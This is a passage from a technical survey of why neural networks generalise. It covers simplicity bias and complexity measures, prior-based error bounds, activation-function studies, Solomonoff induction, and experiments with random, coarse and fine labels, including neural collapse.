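A more general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute it for every string, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated it with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The method splits a string into "words", ending each word where it stops being a copy of something earlier in the string. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, multiplied by log2 of the string's length, which is 7 here. A constant string is defined to have complexity 7. The alternating string splits into three words (0, then 1, then the rest, which repeats what came before), so its complexity is 21. A typical random string splits into many more words.

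Writing K(f) for this approximate complexity, the bound is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b).

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The first, a, is positive and determines how fast the ceiling falls as complexity grows. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling. The second, b, can be positive or negative and raises or lowers the whole ceiling. A rough estimate of a is the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can express, divided by the highest complexity among them.

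The bound comes from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis on input-output maps in general, such as the map from an RNA sequence to its folded shape. It applies when the map has a short description and many inputs lead to the same output. A network architecture meets both conditions. The map from weights to function has a short description, which is to fill in the weights and run the network on every input, and many settings of the weights compute the same function.

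In the perceptron paper, Mingard and colleagues point out several limits of the argument. It proves that any strong bias must be towards simplicity, but not that a network is biased. The rigorous version applies to true Kolmogorov complexity and to sufficiently complex functions, and theorists do not fully understand why the approximate version works so well on small systems. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. In the samples, every common function had low complexity. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of a function's smallest logical formula, gave similar results.

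Valle Pérez and colleagues also estimated how strongly the prior favours real data. Let P(S) be the probability that a randomly drawn network matches all m labels in a training set S. A standard theorem limits the average error ε of networks drawn from the prior on the condition that they fit S:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

The bound on error holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. The higher P(S) is, the lower the bound. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits in two groups (0 to 4 and 5 to 9), the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For small colour photographs, the bound was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%.

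The bound for the digits corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^−620. That is too small for anyone to find a fitting network by drawing weights at random, but it is far larger than the probability of matching 10,000 labels by coin flips, which is about 10^−3010. So even before training, the prior favours the true labels over the average labelling by a factor of more than 10^2,000. These figures rely on an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide.

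### Whether trained networks follow the prior

Conditioning the prior on a perfect fit to the training data gives each function that fits the probability P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the function's prior probability and P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Every other function gets probability zero. If training behaved like random sampling, it would arrive at each function with these probabilities.

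Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on the seven-bit problem. They trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 functions that fit any one training set. They repeated this with many random starts and different training sets, and counted how often training produced each function. The frequencies closely matched the predicted probabilities, with some scatter. The test has two weaknesses. Plain stochastic gradient descent never reached a perfect fit, so they used two variants of it, and the match was much worse when the approximation assumed a smaller spread of weights.

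*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, 2021) made a larger comparison. It found that the two sets of probabilities agree to a first approximation for many datasets and architectures, according to *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues found networks without computing gradients, and that these networks generalised well as often as those trained by gradient descent.

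One explanation is that a function with a high prior probability occupies a large volume of the space of possible weights, so almost any search that ends in a perfect fit is likely to end there. Functions that fit the training data but do badly on other data occupy much smaller volumes.

Evidence suggests that the optimiser also adds its own bias. Pascanu and colleagues found that different optimisers can turn the same initial weights into networks with different internal representations. Valle Pérez and colleagues noticed that after training, the variance of the weights was about a tenth of what they had assumed. When they put the measured values into their error bound, it rose above 50%, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that gradient descent may find flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, more often than the volume of those regions alone would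 predict. The prior of an infinitely wide network also leaves out how real networks adapt their features to the data. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, this adaptation gave real networks a growing advantage over fixed kernels.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the prior accounts for most of the generalisation and the optimiser for the rest. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite studies in which plain and stochastic gradient descent differed by at most a few percentage points in test accuracy. But networks with similar scores on a standard test can differ more on other inputs. In comparisons on images, two networks count as computing the same function if they agree on the training and test images, even if they disagree on others. This agreement is therefore weak evidence of how they treat unfamiliar inputs. On such inputs, Yang and Park's transformers differed widely depending on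 their initial weights and the order of their data.

### Weakening the bias

Networks with a simplicity bias generalise well, but this alone does not show that the bias is the reason. To test this, Mingard and colleagues (2023) changed the prior and kept the rest of the network the same. They used ten-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and +1, and varied σ_w, the spread of the initial weights. When σ_w is large, these networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Random draws of the weights then produce complex functions more often. This method does not work with ReLU networks, whose prior hardly changes with σ_w.

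The networks were trained to fit 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs perfectly, then tested on the other 64. As the counting argument implies, a learner that picked a fitting function uniformly at random did no better than chance. On simple target functions, networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one. On very complex targets, both did badly.

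The networks with σ_w = 8 still had a strong simplicity bias, with the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. But this did not offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. For example, there are about 2^20 times as many functions of complexity 60 as of complexity 40. If a function's probability falls as 2^(−aK) with a = 1, each of the more complex functions is 2^20 times less probable, so the two groups are equally likely. If a = 0.8, each is only 2^16 times less probable, so the complex group is 16 times as likely as the simple one. The total probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity with σ_w = 1, but was concentrated on complex functions with σ_w = 8.

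Larger initial weights could also do harm by disrupting training itself. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks from the prior and the data alone:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m.

Here P(K) is the total prior probability of all functions of complexity K, ε(K) is the error of the best few of them, and m is the number of training examples. The second factor is the chance that a function with that error fits every example. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The formula does not include the optimiser, yet its predictions were close to the results of training for both values of σ_w, so in this small system the change in the prior seems to account for most of the damage.

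The same pattern appeared in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 colour photographs. All reached 100% training accuracy, but their test error rose with σ_w and with depth. These networks are too large for the calculation above, so the explanation applies to them only by analogy. Mingard and colleagues found no way to make the bias much stronger than in ordinary networks, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

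### Changing the activation function

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues traced the simplicity bias to particular components. They drew random weights for many architectures, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and measured how rapidly its output fluctuated and how well that output could be compressed. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width had no effect on complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low, while multiplying internal values by one another, as the attention layers of transformers do, raised it.

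Teney's team also built a network without this bias, which adds up sine waves and gives every frequency the same chance of a large coefficient. With random weights, it produces something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but in practice it was useless for generalisation. The team could reproduce the result of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss but not with this network. This clarifies the result by showing that a randomly found network that fits the training data generalises only if most functions in its weight space are simple.

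A bias towards slowly varying functions is a disadvantage when the target varies quickly. Teney and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of whole numbers into two classes, based on the remainder when a list's sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the correct answer switches as the sum grows. A ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly in all three cases, but it generalised only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three after the researchers tuned a multiplier in front of the activation function, which controls the complexity of the functions the network is biased towards. The faster the answer switched, the larger the multiplier had to be. Some activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough.

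In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for real tasks of this kind. They repeatedly trained new networks in an inner loop, while an outer loop adjusted the networks' activation function, a curve through about 50 movable points, and kept the changes that improved predictions on held-out data.

Learning the activation function hardly helped on four standard image-classification datasets. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that is already widely used. When networks instead had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a scale, the learned activation functions were clearly better than ReLU, and the resulting networks computed functions that fluctuated more. The learned activation functions also helped on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week,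 can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees on these datasets, and the learned activation functions closed the gap. On some of these datasets, however, low complexity was still best.

In the most recent of these studies, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one bias can suit every task. They again tuned the activation functions of small transformers on one task and reused them on others, this time including algorithmic tasks. The tuned models learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic with remainders two to three times as fast as standard transformers. On the nested arithmetic, standard transformers fitted the training data perfectly but made errors on test data that the tuned models avoided. These gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between closely related ones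 such as addition with digits in normal and in reversed order. Many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they had not been tuned for.

On a set of children's stories, by contrast, tuning changed the accuracy of next-token prediction by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. Curves tuned on one language or code dataset also worked about equally well on the others. Standard transformers therefore seem well suited to language and badly suited to arithmetic. But Teney and colleagues tuned each design for a single task, so a single design might still work well for both. Here too, the effects may not persist in larger models.

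### Short programs and Occam's razor

Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that many kinds of real-world data share a low-complexity structure, so one learner with a bias towards simplicity can do well on most of them. Part of their evidence was that language models with random weights produce compressible text. Teney and colleagues confirmed this in *Neural Redshift* with an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, though the complexity of its output changed when they replaced the activation function.

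Ebtekar and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that the only known answer to the no-free-lunch problem is a preference for short programs. *Solomonoff induction* formalizes this preference. It gives each program of ℓ bits a probability of 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. It runs every possible program, discards those whose output contradicts the data so far, and predicts the next bit by a vote among the rest, weighted by their probabilities.

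This method predicts almost as well as any rival that a short program can describe. If a rival has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the rival gives it. With loss measured in bits (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened), the mixture's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most log2(1/w). For a rival with a 100-bit program, the excess is at most about 100 bits, however long the sequence is.

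The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The Lempel-Ziv measure has the same problem, because the string for a seven-bit function depends on the order in which one lists the 128 inputs. If one first lists all the inputs that a function maps to 0, its string is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, which splits into about three words. So every function, even one chosen by coin flips, is simple under some order. Changing the programming language adds at most a constant, the length of a translator, to every program's length. That constant hardly matters for very long sequences, but for a string of 128 bits it can outweigh everything else. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and remark that "simplicity" can seem a catch-all term for any preference.

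They solve this by measuring program length relative to everything the learner can already look up, which they call its *information vantage point*. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but a reader with internet access can obtain it with one short command. They prove that a rival method can beat Solomonoff induction by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains beyond what the vantage point supplies, up to a constant. This makes the arbitrary choice of programming language less important, since any language already in use is available from the vantage point. But the resulting bias is towards whatever is accessible, which differs between learners.

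Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the method is universal in any useful sense. He builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence by computing its probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step and writing down the less likely digit, or either one if they are tied. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, but the sequence follows a computable rule, so a program containing that rule would predict it perfectly. Solomonoff induction avoids this result only because it is incomputable. Sterkenburg adds that for any two versions of the method there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Ebtekar and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is incomputable, and present it as an ideal for unlimited computing power.

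Learning theory does contain a guarantee that looks like Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Give every function a probability P(f) before seeing any data. A function with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εm). Now set a separate threshold for each function,

ε(f) = (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If the error of f is above its threshold, the chance that f fits the data is then at most δ × P(f). These chances add up to at most δ over all functions, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the data has an error no higher than its threshold. For example, with 95% confidence, a function with P(f) = 2^−20 that fits 1,000 examples has an error of at most 1.7% on new inputs from the same source.

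This guarantee comes from committing to the probabilities in advance, so the favoured functions need not be simple, as with the small families of functions discussed earlier. Finding a language in which an already trained model has a short description does not show that the model is accurate. A low P(f) weakens the guarantee for f but does not show that f is wrong.

Real networks favour slowly varying functions over functions with short programs in general. A short program can add up a list of numbers and take the remainder after division by 4, but ReLU networks failed to generalise on this task. Parity also has a short program, but kernels of fully connected networks need an enormous number of examples to learn it. Both functions change their answer after a small change to the input. These results are consistent with the bound on P(f), which allows simple functions to be rare. Ebtekar and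 colleagues cite a proof that functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight space. They leave open whether this extends to all short programs.

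## Experiments that change the labels and keep the inputs

Networks of ordinary size learn much of their measure of similarity during training. It is hard to tell whether that measure comes from the inputs or the labels, because an ordinary training set supplies both. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the pictures in a dataset and replacing the labels with random, coarser or finer ones. If the network learns structure that the new labels do not contain, that structure must come from the inputs and the network's inductive bias.

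### How inputs enter the weights

Gradient descent builds the first layer of a network out of the training inputs, even when the labels are meaningless. Take one unit in that layer, with weights w. From the input x_i it computes z_i = w · x_i, which means multiplying each number in x_i by its weight and adding up the results. Let L_i be the loss on example i, and let the *error signal* δ_i = ∂L_i/∂z_i be the rate at which that loss changes with z_i. The gradient, and the update for n examples with step size η, are then

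∂L_i/∂w = (∂L_i/∂z_i) × (∂z_i/∂w) = δ_i x_i

w_new = w − (η/n) × (δ_1 x_1 + ... + δ_n x_n).

Each update adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the first layer's weights. A label affects the update only through the number δ_i, which sets how much of x_i the update adds or subtracts. For example, a corner pixel may be black (zero) in every picture of a handwritten digit. It then contributes nothing to the sum, so plain gradient descent never changes the weight on that pixel, whatever the labels are. Later layers follow the same rule, with the previous layer's outputs in place of x_i.

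The sum is larger for features that many inputs share. Suppose that 10,000 pictures have a bright upper half, and that every error signal is +1 or −1. If a bright upper half predicts the label perfectly, the signals all have the same sign and add up to a push of 10,000 along that feature. If the labels are random, the signals mostly cancel but typically leave a push of about 100, the square root of 10,000. A detail that occurs in only one picture gets a push of 1. Shared features that predict the label therefore have the most influence at the start of training. With random labels, shared features still have more influence than the details of single pictures, even though only those details can distinguish two similar pictures with different labels.

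### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random labels. They then trained standard image networks on these labels without changing the learning rate or any other setting. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and did so quickly once the loss began to fall. They also fitted every training set in which only some of the labels were random. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on test pictures approached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the networks did not fit random labels perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues had not tuned them for the task.

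No learner could have done better on the test pictures. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that random training labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels, so the expected accuracy with k classes is at most 1/k. The same networks had low test error when trained on the true labels. A perfect fit to the training data therefore doesn't determine whether a network's predictions on other pictures are good or useless, even when the architecture, optimiser and training pictures are the same.

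Random labels leave nothing to learn, but a network can also fit correct training labels and still be useless on other data. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Huang and colleagues, who deliberately "poisoned" networks so that they reached zero training loss but behaved randomly on a held-out test set. Some settings of the weights therefore produce such networks, although ordinary training does not usually find them.

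*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results are a problem for accounts of generalisation that rely on the guarantee for small families of functions. On random labels the error on fresh data has to be high, so a learner restricted to such a family would also have a high training error. Networks have almost no training error on random labels, yet they generalise well when trained on true labels.

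A prior over functions avoids this problem because it lets a learner favour simple functions without excluding complex ones. The guarantee based on P(f) still holds for a probable function that fits true labels, even though it is worthless for the improbable functions that typically fit random labels.

Regularisation cannot be the main explanation either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* notes that the networks generalised without it, and in most cases still fitted random labels very well when Zhang and colleagues turned it on. However, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that regularisation can hinder memorisation of noise without preventing networks from learning real data.

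Arpit and colleagues compared training on real data with training on noise. They used networks with two layers of 4,096 units for handwritten digits and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. On real data, the networks first learned simple patterns shared by many examples, then memorised individual examples. We would expect this order because error signals add up across examples, so a pattern shared by thousands of correctly labelled pictures gets a far larger push than a detail of one picture.

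Zhang and colleagues also found that networks began to fit sooner when the pictures were replaced by random pixels than when the pictures were real and the labels random. This is probably because two photographs of cats resemble each other more than two patterns of noise do, which makes it harder to learn different labels for them. If so, the structure of the inputs affects training even when it only makes fitting harder.

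### What networks learn from random labels

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) compares the first-layer weights of networks trained on randomly labelled pictures with the *principal components* of the inputs. The first principal component is the direction in which the inputs vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. In small patches of photographs, for example, overall brightness usually varies more than fine texture.

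They proved that after training on random labels, the weights have the same principal components as the inputs, in a statistical sense. The proof assumes that the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and that the initial weights favour no direction. Under these assumptions, flipping the sign of the inputs and initial weights along one principal component leaves both distributions unchanged. The labels are random, so they are equally unrelated to the flipped inputs. Flipping the final weights along that component must therefore leave their distribution unchanged too. This is possible only if the weights along that component are uncorrelated with the weights along every other component. The argument holds for any architecture, learning rate or number of random classes.

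Alignment alone is not very informative, because weights spread equally in all directions also satisfy the theorem, and initial weights are spread this way. It is more useful to look at how training changes the spread along each component. In the experiments, the weights' spread along a component typically increased with the inputs' variation along it, but was smaller again for the components with the most variation. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without a formal argument, that larger variation speeds up learning along a component, but that training corrects a component that would otherwise dominate the layer's output.

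The theorem describes the average over many training runs, or one run of an infinitely wide network, and it assumes Gaussian inputs, whereas photographs are not Gaussian. Even so, the filters of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels aligned closely with the principal components of small image patches. Maennel and colleagues pooled 64 filters from each of 70 networks because the pattern was not obvious in individual filters. They found the same alignment with true labels. Their explanation is that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels is nearly independent of what the whole picture shows.

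These aligned weights can help with a later task. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then continued training on 25,000 other pictures. The network learned the new pictures faster than one with ordinary initial weights, whether the new labels were real or random. Training on random labels tends to enlarge the weights, which can speed up later training by itself, so the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round.

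They then reproduced the benefit in a small convolutional network without using random labels. They computed the principal components of the image patches and used them to set the first layer's filters, then repeated this for each later layer using the previous layer's outputs. With ordinary initial weights, the network reached 31% test accuracy on real labels after 100 training steps and 53% after 1,000. With all three convolutional layers set from the images alone, it reached 40% and 56%. The improvement matched that from copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels, so what was useful in those layers came from the inputs.

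Pretraining on random labels can also slow later training. With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, a pretrained VGG16 learned new pictures more slowly than one trained from scratch. Many units in its later layers had specialised to the first set of pictures, and when training switched to the new ones, these units output zero for nearly all of them. This left the network with less usable capacity. Widening the layers reduced the problem. Across a large set of experiments, pretraining on random labels often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. But in the VGG16 examples, final test accuracy on real labels was lower after this pretraining, even when training was faster.

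The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes "benign memorization", in which only the very last layers memorise noisy labels while earlier layers keep general features. It also reports that networks that generalise have similar representations in their deep layers, whereas networks that memorise the same data differ more. This makes sense if the inputs determine which features many pictures share, but not how a network stores arbitrary exceptions.

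### Ten clusters from five labels

Unlike random labels, coarse labels contain some information about the pictures, but they leave out the rest. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, used coarse labels to test *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. In neural collapse, when training continues after a classifier has fitted all its labels, the last-layer representations of pictures with the same label move closer together. The class averages also become evenly spaced, so the averages of three classes would form an equilateral triangle.

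Theorists had explained neural collapse with a model that treats each picture's last-layer representation as a free variable, which training can set to any value. The pictures play no role in this model, so it suggests that only the labels matter at the end of training. Zhu and colleagues found that representations also collapsed with random labels, which seemed to support this.

A standard measure of collapse compares the variation within classes to the variation between class averages. Let Σ_W be the covariance matrix of representations around their class averages, and Σ_B the covariance matrix of the class averages themselves. With C classes, the measure is

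NC1 = (1/C) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, a version of the inverse that exists for every matrix. Collapse means that NC1 approaches zero. But a small ratio does not imply that the remaining variation is random. Suppose that the class averages are 10 units apart, and that each class consists of two groups that are 0.1 apart and 0.01 wide. On a plot of all the data, each class would look like a single point, but under magnification its two groups would be easy to tell apart.

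Yang and colleagues looked for such groups in networks trained on coarse labels. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, without regard to meaning: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on these five labels, which did not distinguish between the two original classes in each pair.

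They then measured the average squared distance between representations for each pair of original classes. If only the labels mattered, two airplanes would be as far apart as an airplane and a dog, which shared a label. If only the inputs mattered, airplanes would be no closer to dogs than to any other class. The result fell between these two and changed during training. The representations first formed ten clusters, one for each original class. Later they collapsed into five, one for each new label, and the standard measures confirmed neural collapse. Yet pictures from the same original class remained closer to one another than to pictures from the class they had been merged with. The ten groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data, long after training accuracy had reached 100%.

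To measure how much of the original classification had survived, Yang and colleagues tried to recover it from the representations:

1. Within each of the five merged classes, they reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide each merged class into two clusters. This gave ten clusters in all, which they treated as new labels.
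3. They trained a linear classifier to predict these new labels from the network's original representations, a procedure known as a *linear probe*.
4. They tested the classifier on the original ten-class test set, using whichever assignment of class names to clusters gave the highest accuracy.

The classifier correctly classified more than 93% of the test pictures, about as many as the same architecture does when trained on all ten labels. The procedure used the true labels only to name the clusters, though it also relied on knowing that each merged class contained two original ones. t-SNE plots can make groups look more distinct than they are, but that would not produce high accuracy on new pictures.

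In a complementary experiment with finer labels, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 labels. Nothing in a cat image predicted whether its label was "cat A" or "cat B", so the network could fit that part of the label only by memorising. Early in training, the representations again formed ten clusters, not 20. Later the two halves of each class moved apart, but at the end of training they were still closer to each other than to other classes. In both experiments, the representations reflected the structure of the inputs before that of the labels.

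Yang and colleagues proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer. In their setting, the inputs form four clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another, and two clusters share each label. If a hidden unit's response to the centre of a cluster with label +1 is s, each step raises s by an amount proportional to s². The unit's responses to both +1 clusters grow because the clusters share a label, but at speeds that depend on where the responses started.

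For example, suppose a unit starts with a response of +0.1 to one cluster and −0.1 to the other, and each response s grows at a rate of exactly s². After 8 units of time, the responses are +0.5 and about −0.06. Since the initial weights are random, about a quarter of the units start with a positive response to the first cluster and a negative one to the second, and another quarter start with the reverse. The hidden layer therefore represents the two clusters differently, although nothing in the labels distinguishes them. Random noise in a single input has less effect, because mainly that one input pushes the weights along the noise, while all the inputs in a cluster push them along its centre.

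The theorem applies only when the output weights are fixed and training ends while the responses are still small, so it does not explain why the ten groups survive neural collapse. It also requires far fewer examples than the cube root of the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 dimensions, whose cube root is less than 15, but the training set has 50,000 pictures.

The result also depends on the architecture. DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but VGG-18 did not separate the original classes within a merged class at any stage of training. Yang and colleagues could not explain this exception. ResNet and DenseNet have connections that skip layers, which VGG lacks, but the researchers did not test whether this was the cause. The learning rate and the penalty on large weights also affected how distinct the original classes were.

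### When coarse labels leave detail unlearned

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves the seemingly opposite result that, under certain conditions, a network trained on coarse labels learns almost nothing about the features that distinguish subclasses.

In their model, each input consists of many patches. Some contain a *common feature*, which every member of a class has, such as the ear shape shared by all cats. Others contain a *subclass feature*, such as the fur of one breed, and the rest contain noise. An easy example has both kinds of feature. A hard example, such as a close-up of fur, lacks the common feature and contains some distracting noise. The network trains only on easy examples. With coarse labels, it reaches a low training loss and classifies new easy examples correctly, but its error rate on hard examples stays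 substantial throughout the very long training time that the theorem covers. With a label for each subclass, its error becomes small on both easy and hard examples.

The proof uses the same weighted sum of inputs as before. If a class has k subclasses of equal size, the common feature appears in all its examples and each subclass feature appears in only one out of k. The common feature therefore receives an update about k times as large. Once the network classifies the training examples confidently using the common feature, the error signals shrink towards zero and the subclass features stop developing. With fine labels, each subclass has its own output. The common feature and the subclass feature are equally frequent among the examples of that subclass, so they grow at similar speeds.

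A linear model shows how the contribution of subclass features depends on the number of subclasses, k. Suppose each example is the sum of a common feature and one subclass feature, the features are equally strong and at right angles to each other, and all weights start at zero. When training has added T units of the common feature to the weights, it has added T/k units of each subclass feature. Subclass features then account for 1/(k+1) of the output, which is a third with two subclasses and about 1% with 100. Without a common feature, the subclass feature accounts for the whole output, however many subclasses there are.

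Hong and colleagues also measured the effect of label detail in a large image transformer. They trained it on 12.7 million photographs from ImageNet21k, with labels from different levels of a concept hierarchy, then tested how well its representation supported a separate task with 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy on that task with a linear probe, which leaves the representation unchanged, and after fine-tuning the whole network.

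| Number of labels in pretraining | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 57.4% | 72.8% |
| 160 | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| 519 | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| 2,281 | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| 5,995 | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| 21,843 | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The photographs were the same in every row, so the labels made a difference. But the theorem describes an extreme that the transformer did not reach. After the transformer was trained with only 38 labels, a linear probe on its representation still reached 57% accuracy among 1,000 classes, where guessing would give 0.1%. The probe used all 1,000 labels, but it could only combine features that the network already computed.

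Finer labels did not always help. Hong and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist with labels of varying detail, then fine-tuned it to sort the pictures into 11 broad groups. Using the 11 groups in both rounds gave an error of 5.25%. Using 1,103 biological categories in the first round lowered the error to 4.79%, while using 6,485 gave 4.84%. Random class labels in the first round gave errors between 6.1% and 6.6%, higher than the 5.87% of a network trained only once on the 11 groups. Detailed labels helped when they matched visible differences that also mattered for the later task.

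Three differences between the experiments explain most of the apparent conflict between Yang and Hong. The most important is whether the merged classes share a feature that is enough to predict the label. Airplanes and dogs have little in common that distinguishes them from cats and ships, so a network has to learn features of each to give them the same label. All cats share features, and a network that learns those can ignore the breeds.

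Yang and colleagues found direct evidence in CIFAR-100 that a network separates classes with the same label less clearly when the classes are similar. The dataset has 100 classes in 20 official groups of five. When they trained ResNet-18 on the official groups, the representations of bicycles and motorcycles mixed, but both stayed separate from the buses, pickup trucks and trains in the same group. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. When they trained it on 20 random groups of the same 100 classes, the original classes were much easier to tell apart. In artificial data, merged clusters were also less separated when they were similar.

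The number of subclasses also differs. Each merged CIFAR-10 class had two, so each subclass's features appeared in half of the merged class's examples. In the experiment with 38 labels, each label covered an average of about 575 of the finest categories, and Hong and colleagues' theorem requires the number of subclasses to grow with the dimension of the input. Yang and colleagues also looked for clusters in the same kind of pictures the network was trained on, whereas the theorem is about new examples that lack the common feature. A network that represents a subclass only faintly could pass one test and fail the other.

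The results are therefore compatible. A network tends to learn distinctions in its inputs that the labels don't mark when those distinctions are large, frequent and useful for predicting the labels. It may learn a distinction only weakly if an easier feature already predicts the label. This account does not explain why VGG-18 failed to separate even airplanes from dogs.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

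Networks learn properties of their inputs in a partly predictable order. Belrose and colleagues tested the *distributional simplicity bias*, the hypothesis that networks use simple statistics of the data before more complex ones. The simplest are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel. Covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, come next, followed by statistics that involve three or more pixels at a time.

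They motivate the hypothesis with a Taylor expansion. For a single input variable x with mean μ, the average loss is

L(μ) + (1/2) L″(μ) × E[(x − μ)²] + (1/6) L‴(μ) × E[(x − μ)³] + ...,

where E stands for the average over the data. The loss thus depends on the variance, then on the third-order statistic, and so on, with rapidly shrinking coefficients. If the derivatives of the loss are well behaved at the start of training, the early terms matter most. As training changes the derivatives, later terms can become important too. Belrose and colleagues offer this as a reason to expect the bias and rely on experiments to test it.

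The form of the first-layer update supports the same conclusion. The update is a sum of the inputs, each weighted by its error signal and by the slope of the unit's activation function at that input. At the start of training, a network gives nearly the same output for every input, so the error signals depend mainly on the labels. If the slope is also the same for all inputs, every example of a class gets the same weight, and the update is a combination of class averages. Covariances and more complex statistics affect the update once an example's weight depends on the example itself.

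Belrose and colleagues trained modern image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them at many points during training on edited ones. The edits gave pictures of one class, as a group, the mean and covariance of another class while changing them as little as possible. An edited airplane still looked roughly like an airplane to a person. A classifier that ignored these statistics would assign edited pictures to the other class much less often than the 10% expected from guessing. Early in training, however, all the classifiers did so more than 10% of the time. ConvNeXt did so over 40% of the time after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps. These rates then fell, often to below 10%.

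They also generated artificial pictures that matched only the simple statistics of each class and were otherwise as random as possible. For CIFAR-10, these pictures looked nothing like airplanes or birds, but networks trained on real pictures classified them fairly well early in training, then got worse at it. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on pictures that matched only the distribution of each pixel than on pictures that also matched the covariances. The decline was small for handwritten digits, probably because simple statistics are enough to generate recognisable digits. Network size hardly affected any of these results.

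Labels matter in these image experiments, because the mean of all cat pictures is defined only once someone has identified the cats. The experiments therefore show which properties of the inputs a network first connects with its labels, but not that it would find the same properties without labels. The experiments on merged classes do show this for the original CIFAR-10 classes.

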